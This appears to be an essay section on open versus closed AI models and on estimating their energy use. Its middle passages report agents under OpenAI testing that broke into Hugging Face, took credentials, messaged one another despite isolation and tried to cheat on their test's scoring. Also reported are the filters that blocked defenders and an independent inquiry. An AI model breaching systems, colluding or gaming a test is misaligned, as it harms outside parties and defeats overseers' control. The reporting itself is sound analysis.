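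Critics of closed models reply that the danger of a release depends on what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the harm that open weights add to what is possible with closed models, web search and other existing tools. It found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison.

OpenAI had called openness unwise, but in August 2025 it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, after assessing how much risk the release would add. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model that the company already offered. They also found that releasing it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models.

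The comparison can miss a large risk that builds up over a series of releases, because each release becomes part of what is already available and the next may look harmless beside it. The comparison is also of little use for judging a model well ahead of all others, which is the kind laboratories are most reluctant to release.

### Openness and large companies

Other critics accept that closed laboratories have too much power but doubt that openness does much to reduce it. *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that a few large companies control the computing power, data and software tools needed to build and run large models. Giving away a model does not loosen this control and can even strengthen it, because outside developers improve the company's technology without pay and get used to its tools. Dimock's opinion piece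 *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* makes the related argument that guardrails can represent humanity as a whole only if some force counters corporate dominance.

BigScience partly supports this objection, as it depended on a French state supercomputer and on Hugging Face's staff. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in openness, because its business is built on people sharing models through its site. But the objection is to the claim that openness spreads power. It need not undermine Luccioni's claim that openness allows examination, since a model released for selfish reasons is as easy to inspect as any other.

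Luccioni seems to have had some sympathy with these critics, and she later wrote a paper with one of the three, Meredith Whittaker. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) argues against the race for scale and disputes the assumption that larger systems are more valuable. If researchers could do more with small models, fewer of them would depend on the companies that can afford large ones.

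### The break-in at Hugging Face

Luccioni wrote in WIRED that the risks in the pause letter were "all hypothetical". In May 2023, the heads of several laboratories signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Luccioni called that risk "very hypothetical" and said the statement served the companies by distracting the public from questions such as consent for the use of data.

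In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

The incident shows a leading developer losing control of its own agents, which harmed another company, and Hugging Face itself wrote that autonomous AI attacks were "no longer theoretical". It does not bear out the letter's most extreme concern, the risk of losing "control of our civilization". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats the incident as a sign that people are losing control of AI agents, while *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, blames poor management and warns against inflated claims. On either reading,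 the harm was real and of the general kind the letter warned about.

Luccioni's "all" was too strong even in 2023. One of the letter's questions was whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, and that May she herself named false and misleading output as a present harm. In her later work, she took the control of AI agents more seriously. She contributed to a newsletter on agents in which Hugging Face's ethics team called safety a key issue. Hugging Face's *Stable Bias* page also lists her as an author of the paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, whose title calls for more than a six-month pause, though only for one kind of system.

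Her case for outside examination held up better than her dismissal of the risks. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging Face described the attack publicly. But Hugging Face found the intruders through its own monitoring and did not need access to OpenAI's model to do that.

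Open weights helped Hugging Face respond to the attack. The company first tried to analyse it with closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) treats the episode as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defenders. But Cointelegraph's *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox* (2026) points out that a model that will analyse attack code for a defender may do the same for an attacker.

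### Scrutiny by permission

Closed laboratories can also agree to let outside evaluators test their models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. By mid-2026 it had also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Unlike open weights, this kind of access can extend to models that a company does not release. The main model in the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule requiring companies to open their public products would not have covered it.

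The inquiry into the break-in is a good test of the approach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is based on six days that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They read unredacted records of the agents' reasoning, which companies rarely show to outsiders, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

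The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Without the investigation, the public would probably not have learned these things from an independent source.

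OpenAI limited what Wijk and colleagues could examine. It chose the dates, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

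The evidence came through OpenAI as well. According to the full report (METR, 2026), the investigators began with about 285 records that the company had selected. OpenAI later invited them back and gave them more, about 1,300 in total, and they substantially revised their findings. They could not run the main model to repeat what it had done, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. There was too much material for them to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and the investigators admit they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

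The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was less impressed, and wanted AI companies to be required, by law if necessary, to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the American transport safety board has after a crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already proposed that companies log such incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious. Luccioni's 2023 proposal was closer to the commenter's, because she wanted audits to have consequences. The investigators at OpenAI could publish what they found, within the agreed limits, but they could not make the company change anything.

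## From measuring open models to estimating closed ones, 2023–2026

After BLOOM, Luccioni compared the energy use of many open models, then sought the same information about the closed models most people use, which she could not measure herself. She and her colleagues invited developers to submit results, counted the few that disclosed anything, and in 2026 launched a method for estimating the missing figures from outside.

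### Comparing models on the same tasks

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) compared single-task models with general-purpose ones on ten tasks, from classifying text to making pictures. The energy per answer differed by orders of magnitude between models and between tasks. General-purpose models are convenient but can waste energy on simple jobs. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, converts the paper's results to a common basis that includes cooling. On that basis, a model uses about 0.0023 watt-hours to classify a text and 0.053 to write ten tokens, or 23 times as much.

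Luccioni then worked with Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce on AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme modelled on the energy labels on household appliances. For each of ten tasks, the project drew 1,000 queries from three datasets. Every model answers the full set ten times on Nvidia's H100 processors. Its score is the average energy the processors use per 1,000 queries, excluding energy used by the rest of the server and by cooling. The scheme gives each model one to five stars, comparing text generators only with models of similar size.

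The project describes two incompatible rules for assigning stars. One divides the range of energy use into five equal bands, and the other gives five stars to the most efficient fifth of the models. If one model used far more energy than the rest, the first rule would give nearly all the others five stars. The figures in watt-hours are more reliable than the stars.

In 2025 the leaderboard ranked 166 models, but few of them were closed, as Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* complained. A company can take part without sharing its model's weights. It runs the test on its own H100s in a software container that Luccioni's team supplies, then uploads the logs and vouches for them. This takes some work, since the model must run with Hugging Face's libraries, and Google would have to move Gemini from its usual chips to H100s. The more likely obstacle is that participation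 is voluntary and a poor rating would be public.

Researchers can measure the energy use of an open-weight model without waiting for the company to disclose it. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Hugging Face measured their energy use within the week. Running on eight Nvidia A100 processors, the larger model used 1.84 watt-hours for a 25-token answer, while Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 used 4.91. These results were useful for comparing models but a poor guide to a commercial service's energy use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, less than a fifth of what the larger gpt-oss model used for its short answer.

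AI Energy Score has a similar limitation because it tests models one query at a time, without the batching that busy services use. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that testing this way can greatly raise the energy per token. They kept the processors fully loaded and measured 86 open-weight models on seven tests of ability. One model used 27 times as much energy as another that scored slightly higher. Researchers can make such comparisons only because the developers released the weights.

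In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts the AI Energy Score leaderboard. Nvidia makes the chips used in the official tests, and if the sale goes through, it will also own the site that publishes the results.

### How much developers disclose

In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues used a list kept by the research group Epoch AI to sort 754 notable models, released between 2010 and early 2025, into three categories. Models had direct disclosure if the developer had reported their energy use or emissions, whether measured or estimated. They had indirect disclosure if the developer had published either the computing used for training or the weights, so that others could make an estimate. The rest had no disclosure.

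Before 2019, no developer on the list disclosed directly, and 17 per cent of models had indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure peaked at 10 per cent of new models in 2022, the year BLOOM was released. It then fell sharply as companies released more commercial models, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new models were again in the "no disclosure" category.

They also looked at which models people used in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models with no disclosure handled 84 per cent of the tokens, those with indirect disclosure 14 per cent and those with direct disclosure 2 per cent. Of the 20 most used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the public, and these shares leave out everyone who used ChatGPT through OpenAI's website.

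The categories favour open models by definition, because a developer that releases weights gets credit for indirect disclosure even if it never mentions energy. That credit is reasonable for inference, since outsiders can measure its energy use once they have the weights, but too generous for training, since they can't determine its energy use from the weights.

Developers that release open weights do not always document their models' environmental impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 10 of 14 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. The ten included closed developers such as Anthropic, but also Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all release open weights. Luccioni's study had counted two DeepSeek models as indirect disclosure. The index is a stricter test, since Mistral and Google are among the ten even though each published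 an environmental study in 2025.

Companies often cite competition as their reason for not disclosing their models' energy use. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies compete too, and still have to label their ingredients. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because energy use per query would give rivals some indication of a model's size and running costs, whereas a list of ingredients reveals less about the cost of making the food. A total for training emissions, or a rating in broad bands, would reveal much less.

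### The 3-watt-hour query

Without figures from the companies, the press settled on an estimate that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The researcher Alex de Vries combined this remark with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and search engines had changed a great deal since 2009.

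The team then checked 100 news articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hour estimate or the comparison with a search, and only 5 called for caution or transparency.

BLOOM's 4 watt-hours per request does not support this number, because most of that energy went to keeping a lightly used copy of the model in memory. Later estimates for busy services, shown below, were about a tenth as high. Bahi gives the last four figures, and Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, identifies the model in Epoch AI's estimate as GPT-4o.

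| Service and source | Watt-hours per request | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues | 4 | Measured on one lightly used copy |
| ChatGPT, de Vries (2023) | 3 | Derived from Hennessy's remark |
| ChatGPT, Epoch AI (2025) | 0.3 | Calculated from outside |
| ChatGPT, Altman (2025) | 0.34 | Company's average, with no method given |
| Gemini, Google (2025) | 0.24 | Company's median, measured in service |

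The secrecy had therefore made the companies look worse than they were, as *Misinformation by Omission* warned it could. Microsoft, which supplies computing to OpenAI, has also argued that outside estimates are too high. A study on its website, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, puts the median query to a large, well-run service at 0.31 watt-hours and finds that well-known estimates based on unrealistic conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. BLOOM's figure is 13 times that median.

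Luccioni and colleagues had said that a proper disclosure should include the hardware, the location, the source of the electricity, the uncertainty, and how the developer divides shared energy among its products. Altman's number came with none of this. Google published its method and stated what it had counted, which matters because its figure of 0.24 watt-hours falls to 0.10 if one counts only the chips actively working on the prompt.

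They also object to how companies calculate emissions. Under current accounting rules, a company can buy renewable energy certificates and report lower emissions than it would if it based its figures on the grid that supplies its data centres. Luccioni and colleagues want AI companies to be required to use the local grid's emissions instead.

Both companies' figures are also for ordinary requests, and a median in particular doesn't show how much energy the most demanding ones use. Bahi's reference values are 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for an answer from a model that reasons at length first, and 150 for a task given to a coding agent, a program that calls a model many times. The figures for short answers agree fairly well, but only Google measured its own in service, and there is much less evidence on agents.

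### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to include a model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation. They must give this to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but the public does not see it. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The requirement appears in a list about how the provider developed the model, so it probably does not cover the energy used to answer users' requests.

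The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from this documentation if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses one. A smaller open developer may therefore have to record less about its energy use than a closed competitor. As in Luccioni's categories, publishing the weights partly substitutes for documentation.

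*Misinformation by Omission* calls for compulsory public reports for each model, possibly as a condition of access to public markets and funding. Without such a rule, customers comparing two closed models have to rely on estimates.

### CLEER

Luccioni left Hugging Face in 2026 and co-founded Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, in May. Gamazaychikov is its chief executive. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026) lists both among its expert advisers, under the new company's name. On 29 September, Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which uses measurements of open models to estimate the energy use of closed ones.

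The method has four steps:

1. **Testing.** The group ran more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, over 2,400 times. It varied the hardware, the number of requests handled together and the way it split each model across processors, and recorded how energy and performance changed.
2. **Mapping.** It matches each closed model to the open models that most resemble it in observed performance. Performance here seems to mean speed rather than intelligence, since it changes with the hardware.
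3. **Projection.** It places the closed model on the power curves measured for those open models, which gives an estimate of energy per token.
4. **Distribution.** It gives the result as a range, because several open models and several set-ups could fit the same observations.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* then applies these estimates to chat and agent sessions of different sizes, based on public records of real use.

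The group estimates Gemini's energy use differently because Google runs the model on its own chips, and outsiders have no tool for measuring their energy use directly. The group starts from Google's published figure for chip energy and adjusts it using Gemini's observed performance, the chips' published power ratings and assumptions about how Google runs them. It then uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible values, and takes the spread of the results as the range.

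According to the group, the energy used for the same task can vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. On average, the companies' most capable models use nearly four times as much energy as their lightweight ones. A typical agent session uses 27 times as much as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy session uses more than 100 times as much. The cheaper model uses more energy in about one comparison in five, so price is an unreliable guide to energy use.

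The dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens to process, but in practice some models write far more than others to do the same job. Yang and Armour found that turning on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its energy use by about 3.7, and that differences in the number of tokens accounted for 60 to 85 per cent of the variation in energy between set-ups (on a logarithmic scale). A model that uses more energy than others on the dashboard could therefore use less in practice if it writes fewer tokens.

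The 27-fold figure likewise depends on what counts as a typical session. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a heavy user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, calculated from session logs that the median session used about 600 watt-hours, with a range of 250 to 1,200. That is four times Bahi's value for a single agent task. The difference may reflect longer sessions, but it shows that a particular user can learn little from a single multiple.

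Sustainable AI Group also reports that newer models do not use noticeably less energy than older ones. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding that efficiency is improving quickly, since companies can use the savings to run larger models. CLEER compares energy per token and does not measure how useful the output is.

### Can anyone check the estimates?

CLEER could not exist without open weights, which let the group vary the conditions and measure the results. The mapping is harder to verify because two services can be equally fast but use very different amounts of energy. One may have better chips, pack more requests together or keep more spare machines running. Yang and Armour's results suggest how large the error could be. Even on the same hardware, energy per token varied between 3-fold and 10-fold across the middle 80% of the set-ups they tested.

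The group can test the mapping on open models by estimating their energy use without the measurements, then comparing the two. But that would not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic runs its models in some way the tests did not cover. The few company figures that exist are not an independent check, because the group has already used them to calibrate the method. Comparisons between Gemini and other companies' models are the least reliable because they mix two methods.

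The group accepts that the developers' own data would be better, and designed CLEER so that trustworthy measurements could replace its estimates. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap (*Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?*, 2026) that he hoped any company that thought the results were wrong would "prove it with some actual data". This puts some pressure on companies, but they have a reason to respond only if the estimates make their models look worse than they are.

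The dashboard's emissions figures also depend on rather pessimistic assumptions. By default, the electricity comes from gas generators at the data centre, at 640 grams of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour, although AI Energy Score's own guidance is that most data centres draw on the grid. That guidance gives 402 grams for efficient gas turbines. The default for data-centre overhead (PUE) is 1.45, an American average, while the median in Bahi's sources for AI services is 1.13. Compared with using 402 grams and 1.13, the two defaults roughly double the emissions from running the servers. Users can change both, but many will quote the default figures.

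Sustainable AI Group has a commercial interest in the subject. It advises companies on their AI emissions and developed CLEER with Etsy, Hg and Sovos, which wanted such figures. It offers model-specific factors on request and plans a data feed for carbon-accounting software. If developers fully disclosed their own figures, there would be much less need for these estimates, though clients might still pay for help using the real ones.

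The licences reflect this interest. Anyone may reuse the code, even commercially, and the documentation with credit, but the public data are for non-commercial use only. Academic critics can therefore examine the data, but a rival consultancy cannot build a product on them. CLEER's data licence restricts even a company that only wants to report its emissions accurately, whereas BLOOM's licence restricted uses that its makers thought harmful.
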